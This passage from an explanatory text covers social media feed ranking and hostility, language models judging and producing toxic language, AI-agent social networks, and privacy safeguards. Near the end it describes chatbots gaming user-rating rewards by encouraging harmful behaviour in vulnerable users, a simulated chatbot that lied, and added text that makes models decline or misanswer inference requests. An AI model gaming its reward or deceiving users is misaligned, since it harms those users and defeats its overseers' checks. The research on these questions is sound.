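Each p is the predicted chance that this user will react in a particular way, such as liking the post, and each w is how much that reaction counts. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

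In an invented example, a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. A calm post about a new cycle lane has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. A hostile post about cyclists has chances of 0.04 and 0.05, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54 and ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it. Other weights give other results:

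| Weight of a comment | Calm post | Hostile post | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Calm |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | Hostile |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1.54 | Hostile |

The predictions are the same in every row. The hostile post ranks first once a comment counts for more than 1.5 likes. The formula gives a comment the same weight whether the reader is appalled or delighted.

### Facebook's reaction weights

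Internal Facebook documents that journalists reported on in 2021 record several changes to such weights. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how the company weighted the emoji reactions it had added beside the like button. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than a like and indicates a stronger emotional impression.

| Period | Weight of "angry", in likes | Weight of "love", in likes |
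|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Staff had warned early on that the weights could favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing toxicity, misinformation or low-quality news. Managers nevertheless dropped a plan to give different emoji different weights worldwide. After the company later set the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The company adjusted other signals in the same period, so the zero weight may not account for all of the improvement. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for its size.

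Reason (2021) objected that this account leaves out "love" reactions. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so with equal weights "love" contributed about 25 times as many points. That is a fair correction to the idea that anger dominated Facebook's ranking, but platform-wide totals don't show which posts gained. Angry reactions were concentrated on the problematic posts, which could gain from the weight even if most of the points went to harmless ones.

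Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the ranking scheme Facebook introduced in 2018 gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. The company said it wanted to encourage meaningful contact between friends and family, and it was also worried that people were commenting and posting less. Time spent on the platform then fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed.

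High scores could also defeat Facebook's safety measures. The company could halve a post's score when software classified it as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion, enough to stay at the top of the feed even after being halved.

### Do rankings show people more hostility?

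Ranking may show people more hostility, make those people more hostile, and lead authors to write more hostile posts. Critics of these systems often treat these effects as a single claim, but each needs its own evidence.

The Facebook documents support the claim about what people see, but only through the company's own summaries. Milli and colleagues tested the claim independently on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from.

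The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more animosity towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt slightly worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' text showed the same overall pattern as the users' ratings.

To test whether users want the angry tweets that the ranking shows them, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time on a platform that has since changed its name and software.

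A more recent experiment had similar results. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady led a team that built three feeds for Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. Reviewers at *Nature* assessed the plan before the study began, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 users each received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

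Part of the effect may come from politics rather than outrage. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A system could therefore spread hostility just by showing more politics. That can't explain the Twitter audit, though, because the gap in anger was widest when the researchers compared only political tweets.

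### Do rankings make readers more hostile?

Researchers usually measure hostility between political camps as affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest early experiments, whose main results were published in 2023, found no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of consenting users. Some participants received chronological feeds, some saw no reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed did substantially change the political content people saw and reduce the time they spent on the platforms.

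Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual. The results still hold for the feeds people had that autumn, but they are weaker evidence about a normal year. Milli and colleagues add that experiments on individual users can't detect what happens if a ranking changes what everyone posts.

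Another possibility is that the harm had already occurred. People who have used a ranked feed for years follow accounts it suggested, and they still see those accounts after switching to a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

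Switching the ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations and made them more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Finding no effect from switching a ranking off therefore doesn't prove that the ranking never influenced anyone.

But the same experiment weakens this defence for hostility. Affective polarization didn't change significantly in either direction, even among people who were new to the ranked feed. Lasting habits can explain why policy views didn't change when the ranking was switched off, but not why feelings about the other party didn't change when it was switched on.

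A better explanation is that swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one changes too much at once. It replaces entertainment, news and friends' posts along with the hostile ones, and keeps recent hostile posts from accounts the user follows. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, they had a language model score the political posts in people's X feeds on eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts showing at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

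The researchers ran two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in total. After three days of normal use, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feed for a week, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. The other added extra hostile posts from the treatment group's own political side, which raised exposure by 23%. The group shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than its control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and the group shown more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed also found about 5 points less anger in the group shown fewer hostile posts and about 5 points more in the group shown more, but the differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

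Both confidence intervals almost reach zero. If the number of hostile posts is what matters, it is also odd that removing nearly all of them had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, though the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ a good deal. Still, opposite treatments moved people in opposite directions, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single result would be.

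Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such changes last. They altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and the other participants each had one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
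- doing the same while moving insults, outrage and attacks on groups down
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing them with political posts likely to interest both sides
- adding news from reliable and politically varied sources

Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by an average of 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. They compare it with the 2.1 points from the X experiment, but the measures differ. Their figure includes people becoming cooler towards their own party, so feelings towards the other party must have warmed by less than 1.5 points.

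Of the five rankings, only the one that moved insults and outrage down and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on their own. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile posts down had no significant effect, although the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish this ranking from the one that moved hostile posts down. The researchers found no change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for the other side. About 40% of participants completed the final survey. The overall effect on polarization was one of ten main outcomes and only narrowly passed the usual test of significance, so the result needs to be replicated.

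In the Bluesky study, the engagement-based feed also changed what users believed about others. They came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Underestimating that disapproval might make insults seem normal even to someone who does not dislike anyone more than before.

The experiments provide evidence that hostile posts have a small effect on how people feel about their political opponents, at least in the United States around an election. They provide much weaker evidence that ranking is a main cause of political hatred. A Facebook spokesman made a similar point in 2021, saying that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before the platforms existed.

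### Do rankings lead authors to write more hostile posts?

Publishers and political parties see which of their posts do well and can adapt. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking system favoured divisive posts. One list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

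The most specific evidence comes from an April 2019 Facebook report quoted by Hagey and Horwitz. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output, and attributed the rise to the change in ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

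The people who made these statements were in a position to know why they changed their posts, but they also had a reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness. The 80% figure is one team's estimate. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier on any platform.

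Most ordinary users don't study their audience figures as a party's media team does, and they don't seem to respond the same way, at least not quickly. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what participants themselves posted, liked or shared.

None of the feed experiments could test the effect on professional authors. If researchers change the feeds of 2,000 people, a politician with a million followers still gets practically the same reward for an insult. A proper test would change the ranking for all the followers of randomly chosen authors, or for whole countries at different times, and then compare what the authors write. Only the platforms can do that on a large scale. The measured effects might therefore be too small, because if authors also became less hostile, readers would benefit from that as well as from the new ranking. Stray and colleagues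 expect this, but nobody has shown it yet.

### Language models as judges of tone

A language model could make engagement-based ranking more harmful by improving its predictions. A new post has no likes or comments to learn from, but a model might predict from its wording that it will start an argument. If the ranking system weights comments heavily, it could then push the post to the top within seconds of publication. The experiments above didn't test this, so the size of the risk is unknown. Language models can also write hostile posts.

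The same ability lets a company subtract points for hostility:

new score = old score − λ × hostility

Suppose a model rates the hostile post about cyclists 0.8 for hostility and the calm one 0.1, and the company sets λ at 0.5. With a comment weight of 10, the hostile post falls from 0.54 to 0.14 and the calm one from 0.20 to 0.15, so the calm post now ranks first. At λ = 0.4, the hostile post would still rank first. Somebody has to choose λ, as with the comment weight. Piccardi and colleagues used the same classifier both to hide hostile posts and to add them, so the direction of the effect depended on the people using it.

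Tone is also hard to judge. Stray and colleagues removed a classifier meant to recognise nuance because it mostly detected long comments. They also dropped others, including one for profanity, that flagged too many constructive posts. A system that demotes anger may also demote posts by people with good reason to be angry. During the debate over the emoji weights, one Facebook employee noted that posts provoking anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

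Asking users what they want to see would avoid having a company decide which anger is legitimate. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting roughly 20 tweets per person according to that person's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Using hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. Combining users' wishes with a judgement of tone may therefore work better than using either alone, although a platform can choose from far more than 20 tweets.

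Platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access, which makes it harder to test such rankings independently. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explores using AI agents in place of human users. That could help researchers discard bad ideas cheaply, but measuring a simulated reader's warmth towards Republicans does not replace measuring a real reader's.

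Companies may also refuse a change that reduces engagement. When staff proposed extending a limit on viral reshares in 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unwilling to launch it if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the company's interaction score. The experiments suggest that the loss of engagement is often small. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and Bluesky users whose feed limited extreme voices enjoyed the platform more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed.

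The six-month experiment had more mixed results. On average, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults and outrage lower did not make their experience significantly worse.

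## Generating, provoking and misjudging toxic language

A platform that ranks insults lower has to recognise them first, and the words alone are often not enough. "I know where you live" is a joke from a friend who wants a borrowed drill back, and a threat from a stranger after an argument online. A reader tells the two apart by working out who is talking to whom, what happened before and what the speaker wants. Software that can do this could protect people from abuse, but it could also help someone write abusive messages.

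### What a remark implies, and to whom

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) presents a form for recording what a post implies about people. One example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which a filter that looks for insults would let through because it contains no rude words. The completed form names the targeted group (women) and the implied statement (that women are less qualified). Other fields record whether the post is offensive, whether the writer seems to have intended offence, whether the post is sexual, whether it targets a group or just an individual, and whether the writer seems to belong to that group.

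Crowd workers filled in the form for 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to do the same. It was fairly good at deciding whether a post was offensive, with an F1 of about 79 out of 100, but poor at explaining why. It tended to repeat a stock stereotype about the targeted group instead of stating what the post implied.

The form has no field for the listener or the situation. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which Mathur and colleagues cite for toxicity in *Social Caption*, added both. Its main example is "your English is very good", which is praise when a language teacher says it to a student but can imply that people who aren't white don't speak English as a first language when a white man says it to a non-white colleague. Given the remark, the situation, the speaker and the listener, a model writes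 out the speaker's intent, the group concerned, the difference in power, the implied meaning, the listener's likely feelings, what the listener may conclude or do, and the type of offence, if any.

To test whether models use this context, Zhou and colleagues took remarks from a crowd-sourced collection of microaggressions, everyday slights that the speaker may not intend. For each remark, GPT-3.5 wrote one setting that made it harmless and one that made it offensive. The main test used 172 remarks for which three human raters agreed about both settings. A model that sees only the remark must give the same answer for both settings, so it scores exactly 50%. The false-alarm figures in the table are derived from the paper's precision and recall.

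| Model | Offensive versions flagged | Harmless versions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, without context | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 99% | 89% | 55% |
| Smaller trained model, with context | 99% | 66% | 67% |
| Larger trained model, with context | 97% | 54% | 71% |

Context clearly helped, but even the best model interpreted more than half of the harmless versions as offensive. GPT-3.5 explained one remark as implying that people of colour are not typically articulate, although neither the remark nor its context mentioned them. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

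### Abuse written for one reader

A bully could use the same predictions. If a model can predict that a sentence will make someone feel worthless or dread going to work, it can also search for the sentence most likely to do so. This is the same calculation as in personalised persuasion, except that the goal is to hurt someone rather than change their opinion.

A message can be toxic without containing a rude word. "Your dad must be so proud" is kind to most people, but cruel to someone whose father has just cut off contact. A filter that checks only the words will pass it. A model could learn of the estrangement through attribute inference from the person's own posts.

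Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their frames, data and models against the people they are meant to protect. They did not test this, so the citation in *Social Caption* supports a warning but not a measured effect. Erol, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that open vision-language models gave toxic responses 16.13% of the time on average and insulting ones 9.75%. These rates show gaps in the models' safety training, but they don't measure whether the responses would hurt a particular reader more than a stock insult would, or whether better social reasoning made them worse.

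Tailoring an insult to its target may not make it much more hurtful. In the persuasion experiments, messages fitted to the reader usually did little better than a good generic message, and a slur can already hurt most members of the group it names. But what hurts people may vary more than what convinces them, especially when an insult concerns a bereavement or a family quarrel. Researchers could test this without hurting anyone by describing a fictional person's life to raters and asking them how much generic and tailored insults would hurt that person, without telling them which insults were tailored.

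### Personas and hostile company

Models can also become toxic by imitating someone, without needing to understand how an insult feels. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models playing political users on social media wrote few toxic replies until the researchers showed them examples of those users' posts. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a technology forum, where agents described in their instructions as "moderately toxic" wrote more toxic text than agents described as civil.

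It is harder to establish whether agents make one another more toxic. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a post and that of its replies. When the researchers grouped the five most toxic agents with the least toxic one, the agents became more toxic, including the mild one. In the technology forum, however, comments did not become more toxic as a thread went on, although they were more toxic than opening posts. The toxicity of posts and replies can also be correlated without one influencing the other, because a heated subject may provoke everyone who writes about it.

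In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation by running 200 pairs of simulated discussions with GPT-4o mini. The two discussions in a pair had the same opening post, agents and order of speaking, and differed only in whether the first agent to reply was instructed to be hostile or constructive. All the other agents had neutral instructions.

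Software scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1. The hostile agent raised the average score of the other agents' messages by 0.27 when they could see the whole conversation, and by 0.17 when they saw only the message they were answering. With the whole conversation visible, one message in twenty scored above 0.93 in the hostile condition, so a few agents became openly abusive while many stayed polite.

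Long-running agents often keep a running summary instead of the full conversation. Wang and colleagues tested whether hostility carries over when a conversation is summarized. Every summary scored below 0.5, the threshold for a typical filter to flag it, but the messages that followed averaged 0.141 in the hostile condition and 0.001 in the constructive one. A summary can leave out the insults but still describe the discussion as a fight, and the next agent may then continue it.

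The agents in this version also saw the message they were answering, which could itself be hostile. When they saw only the summary, the paper's two measures differed widely. Messages written directly after a summary scored 0.097 higher in the hostile condition, but the average over all the other agents' messages rose by 0.012. When the experiment was repeated with a small Llama model, the effect after clean-looking summaries was 0.015, which is hard to distinguish from zero. There is therefore strong evidence that agents pick up open hostility, but weaker evidence that a bland summary can transmit it.

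The experiment shows that exposure to a hostile agent causes toxicity in others, but it does not show that social reasoning causes it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model tends to match the tone of the text it receives, which even a model with very poor theory of mind could do. To test the role of social reasoning, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models that differ in that ability but are otherwise alike.

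### Two social networks of AI agents

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents post. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used software to label about 2.5 million of its posts and comments from early 2026 and classed 3.1% as toxic, meaning harassment, insults, or hateful or demeaning language. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic, so by this rough comparison the agents were no more toxic than people. The paper's broader figure of 27.6% also includes manipulative rhetoric (17.3%) and malicious content such as scams (7.2%).

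Ten of the 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items. Together they received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so the other agents did almost nothing to discourage them. A person sets up each agent and may have told it what to write, which makes it hard to say how much of this behaviour comes from the models.

Toxic posts and toxic comments tended to go together. Toxic posts drew 29.8% of toxic comments, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that the hostility comes largely from the commenters, not from the posts they answer. But toxic content was so rare that the share would have been only about 3%, roughly a tenth of the actual figure, if toxic comments had fallen at random and toxic posts had drawn as many comments as others. The subject may explain part of the link, since more than a third of political items were toxic. Long quarrels had little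 chance to develop, because in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply of its own.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, examined Chirper.ai, an older network of this kind where 32,000 active agents wrote 7 million posts between April 2023 and May 2024. They found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once. Toxic posts could still have been rare, because the average agent wrote about 219 posts. If every agent had written that many, a 0.17% chance of toxicity per post would have been enough to produce the 31%.

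Most toxic posts on Chirper came from the many moderately toxic agents, not from a few extreme ones. Toxic agents were less likely to cluster together than toxic people on human networks. For 80% of the toxic agents, toxic posts drew slightly less engagement than their other posts, but for the remaining 20% they drew far more. The study is descriptive, so it can't show whether the agents learned toxicity from one another.

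### Moderation that silences the wrong people

Poor social reasoning can also do harm. A moderation system learns from examples that people have labelled. If those people are quicker to find offence in an unfamiliar dialect, the system learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. It may then remove harmless posts by the minorities it is supposed to protect.

Sap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this link between dialect and toxicity labels, and they warn that their own collection could produce it. Of the workers who labelled the posts, 82% were white and 4% were Black. By an automatic estimate, 78% of the posts were in English typical of white Americans, and fewer than 10% showed signs of African-American English.

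Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves as a joke or a sign of belonging. The form includes a question about this, but only one model ever recognised such use, finding 14% of these posts during development and none in the final test. The human workers also had trouble, and their agreement on this question was only modestly better than chance.

Irony can mislead people as well as models. The writer of one post in the collection says that all-female casts are bothersome, then admits to never having noticed the hundreds of films with no women in them. Human annotators took the post to imply that women aren't good actors or can't play leading roles. The model found nothing demeaning, which Sap and colleagues count as a failure to detect subtle bias. But the post reads most naturally as a joke about people who complain about all-female casts. If it is, the model was right, and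 a moderator who trusted the human labels would have removed a post that defended women.

People who report abuse often have to quote it, so their posts contain the same words as the abuse. A filter that ignores who is speaking, and why, can't tell the victim from the abuser. A model that receives the context may still fail to use it, as GPT-3.5 did when it flagged 89% of the harmless versions in the test by Zhou and colleagues. These test-set errors don't measure how many legitimate posts platforms remove or who wrote them. The cause of the errors is clearer than it is for tailored abuse, because the models fail when the words look offensive but the situation makes them harmless.

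### Better moderation and more civil conversation

Context improves a model's explanations as well as its verdicts. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge whether a model's explanations were plausible. All three accepted 75.5% of the explanations when the model had the context both in training and in use, compared with 66.5% when it never had the context. An explanation such as "implies that women are less qualified" gives a moderator a specific claim to dispute, which a score of 0.7 does not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that moderators could use the explanations, but did not test whether moderators make better decisions with them.

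Sap and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also recommend counter-speech, which means answering a hostile post instead of deleting it. A good answer has to address what the post implies. Replying to the sentence about hiring by defending high standards misses the hidden claim that hiring more women would lower them. A model that identifies that claim could help a person write the reply, but neither group measured whether such replies persuade anyone or calm an argument.

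The experiments that moved hostile posts down people's feeds are direct evidence that language models can improve the tone of what people read. The models only had to recognise hostility in the text of a post, which is easier than judging a remark between two people who may be friends.

Hashemi and Macy tried to make AI agents more considerate in what they post. They asked each of 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether it would share one of those posts again. Half of the agents were first prompted to consider the harm the post could do, and these were 43% less willing to share it. This suggests that reasoning about other people can reduce toxicity as well as contribute to it. However, the study measured what the agents said they would do, not what they posted afterwards, and the prompt hinted at the desired answer.

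The timing of moderation also matters. When Wang and colleagues removed or rewrote toxic messages before the software summarised them, the hidden effect on later messages almost disappeared, but more than half of it remained when they rewrote only the finished summaries that a filter flagged.

Context-aware moderation of conversations between people raises a privacy problem that these tests don't address. Zhou and colleagues gave their models descriptions such as "white person" and "Black person", or "parent" and "daughter". A platform seldom knows such things about its users, so it would have to ask for them or infer them from what people write. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to infer the identities of real authors. A platform might have to keep a record of who is gay to avoid deleting a joke that uses a reclaimed slur. For private messages, it can more simply ask the recipient,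 who usually knows whether the message was a joke.

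## Technical and design safeguards

A platform can ask the recipient whether a message was a joke instead of inferring it. But most safeguards have to work on systems that do collect data and draw inferences. They can take effect when a device collects data, a model makes an inference, someone uses the result, or someone audits the system.

### Collecting less

Data minimisation means collecting only what a task needs and keeping it only as long as the task lasts. A home robot can record only while someone is talking to it. If that is 20 minutes a day, it records 1.4% of the day, and people in the survey by Mathur and colleagues were far more willing to allow this than continuous recording. The rule fails when speech from the television triggers recording, and it doesn't protect visitors in the room. It also does little for a call-centre agent, whose interactions fill the working day.

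On-device processing keeps the recording on the user's phone or headset, but whether it protects the user depends on what else the device sends out. If Marta's headset worked out that she sounded tired and showed the coffee cup only to her, her supervisor would learn nothing. If it also sent the supervisor a daily count of cups, her voice would stay private, but the supervisor would learn how often the headset had judged her tired.

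Local processing can be slower than cloud processing. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) describes a text anonymiser that runs on the user's own machine. It rewrites a text in 0.64 seconds, about as fast as the cloud models tested. A full round, in which it also checks what a reader could still infer, takes 13.8 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the cloud models.

Deleting data protects people from analysis by later, better models. A phone call that nobody had time to listen to in 2019 is now cheap to transcribe and analyse. But deleting a recording doesn't delete the scores, summaries and copies made from it. If Securus deleted all its recordings of prisoners' calls, it would still have the model it built from them. Users also can't easily check whether a company has deleted their data.

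### Rewriting text so that models can deduce less

Ordinary anonymisers mask names, addresses and similar items but miss clues that depend on knowledge of the world. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark danced at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona.

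Their method uses one language model as an attacker and another as an editor. The attacker infers what it can about the writer and explains how, the editor changes the revealing passages, and the attacker tries again. On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of traits correctly from the original text and 66.3% after a commercial tool from Microsoft had masked it. After five rounds of rewriting, it inferred 41.6% correctly. In a separate study with 50 people, most raters considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones.

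Using a cloud model for this means sending the private text to another company, which GRASP avoids. During training, its small model writes eight versions of each text, and a frozen copy of the model plays the attacker and judges how useful each version still is:

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

The privacy score rises when the attacker guesses fewer traits or guesses them less confidently. Versions that lose too much of the original or differ too much in length receive a penalty instead. When the researchers tried penalising only the attacker's correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to fool that attacker, and a stronger model could still recover some of them.

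The table shows results for 723 comments by invented people. The last two columns are scores from an AI judge, where 1 means no loss.

| Version | Traits inferred correctly | Overall utility | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 0.42 |

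The overall utility score looks better than the loss of meaning would suggest because it also includes readability, which stayed near 1 throughout and does not measure whether a sentence keeps its writer's meaning.

One comment in the test reads "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", which suggests a low income. Microsoft's tool finds nothing to mask and leaves the comment unchanged. The large cloud models replace "paycheck" with a word such as "income" but keep the complaint about money. GRASP rewrites the comment as "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live". Anyone could say that, rich or poor, so it no longer suggests a low income. A friend who read the original might have offered help, but the new sentence gives no sign that the writer is struggling.

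Even the most private version hardly protected income overall. The attacker inferred it correctly 56.1% of the time from the originals and 53.6% from the rewritten comments. With only a few income brackets to choose from, an attacker will often guess correctly by chance. A comment's topic can also reveal a trait by itself. Staab and colleagues removed every mention of the writer's sex from a post about shades of lipstick, and the model still guessed it.

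*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) treats the choice between privacy and usefulness as a risk assessment that depends on the purpose of the text. A whistleblower might accept losing half the meaning, but someone recommending a restaurant wouldn't. A better model, or one with more background knowledge, may infer more from the anonymized text, so neither person has a guarantee of privacy. The eight traits GRASP covers don't include health or political views.

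### Hiding emotion in voice and video

Software can hide signs of emotion by flattening the pitch of a voice, evening out its pace or replacing a face with an animated one, but hiding only one signal leaves the others. When Jia and colleagues tested models on clips with blurred faces, some recognised emotions much better with the sound than without it. This wasn't a test of masking software, but it suggests that masking only the face would achieve little. The speaker's words may also reveal the emotion.

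A mask can also hide emotion from the person who is meant to hear it. Marta's bereaved caller needs to hear her quiet, slow voice. The phone system could send him her unaltered voice and give the scoring software a flattened copy, but her employer would have to set it up that way.

### Models that refuse to infer

A developer can train a model to refuse to guess a stranger's age or health. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that such safety training did not protect people at the time. According to Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, models that refuse to explain how to build a bomb still answer requests to guess personal details, because those requests look harmless. Many of them are harmless, such as a teacher asking what reading level a pupil's essay suggests, and a blanket refusal would block those too.

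Yan and colleagues offer writers software that rewrites a post and adds a short piece of text that makes a model decline to analyse it. On open models, this cut the accuracy of trait inference from around 50% to below 5%. The software needs a model's internal probabilities to find text that works, so for closed models it can only rewrite the post. An attacker could also delete the added text, which looks odd. For models that answer anyway, the researchers offer a version that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, such as the wrong sex. This hides the writer's real traits but creates a false record that someone may act on.

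### Training that narrows group gaps

Pang and colleagues, whose tests found gender gaps in speech models, also tried to reduce them. Their training method adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = average error + λ × (largest gap between men and women in any language)²

The gap is an average of four measures of the difference between men and women. The weight λ sets how much the gap matters. The table shows the results for speech without a transcript.

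| λ | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 46.1% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 37.9% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 2.5 |
| Adjusted during training | 54.3% | 4.3 |

With λ at 10, the system treats men and women more equally mainly because it recognises emotions poorly in both. The adjusted version raises λ only while the gap exceeds a target, and it achieved the best accuracy with a slightly smaller gap than ordinary training. That gap is an average across languages, and in German the difference in accuracy between men and women was 9.2 points, compared with 3.3 before any training. When the model also received transcripts, Pang and colleagues found no improvement in the average gap over ordinary training.

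Narrower gaps help people whom a system would otherwise misread, but an employer may also find a fairer system easier to justify.

### Changing what chatbots are rewarded for

In the worked example of training on user ratings, a chatbot that encouraged only the vulnerable 2% of users in harmful behaviour raised its average rating from 0.790 to 0.802. A developer could cancel that gain by subtracting a penalty whenever a reviewer catches such a reply. The gain of 0.012 comes from 2% of conversations, so honesty pays better if:

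share of harmful replies caught × penalty > 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6

Reviewers have to catch more than 60% of the harmful replies if the penalty is 1 point, but only 6% if it is 10 points. With the larger penalty, however, each false alarm also deducts 10 points, and the chatbot may learn to avoid sensitive subjects altogether. It may also find a form of harm that reviewers don't recognise, as the simulated booking chatbot did when it could no longer lie.

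Companion apps could take the simpler step of no longer rewarding long conversations. A company could ask users a week later whether they were glad they spent the time, and train on their answers. That should discourage the "one more thing" reply, which keeps people talking without enjoying it. This method would work less well for someone so attached to a companion that they approve of everything it does. The company would also lose some revenue, as a social network might if it ranked hostile posts lower.

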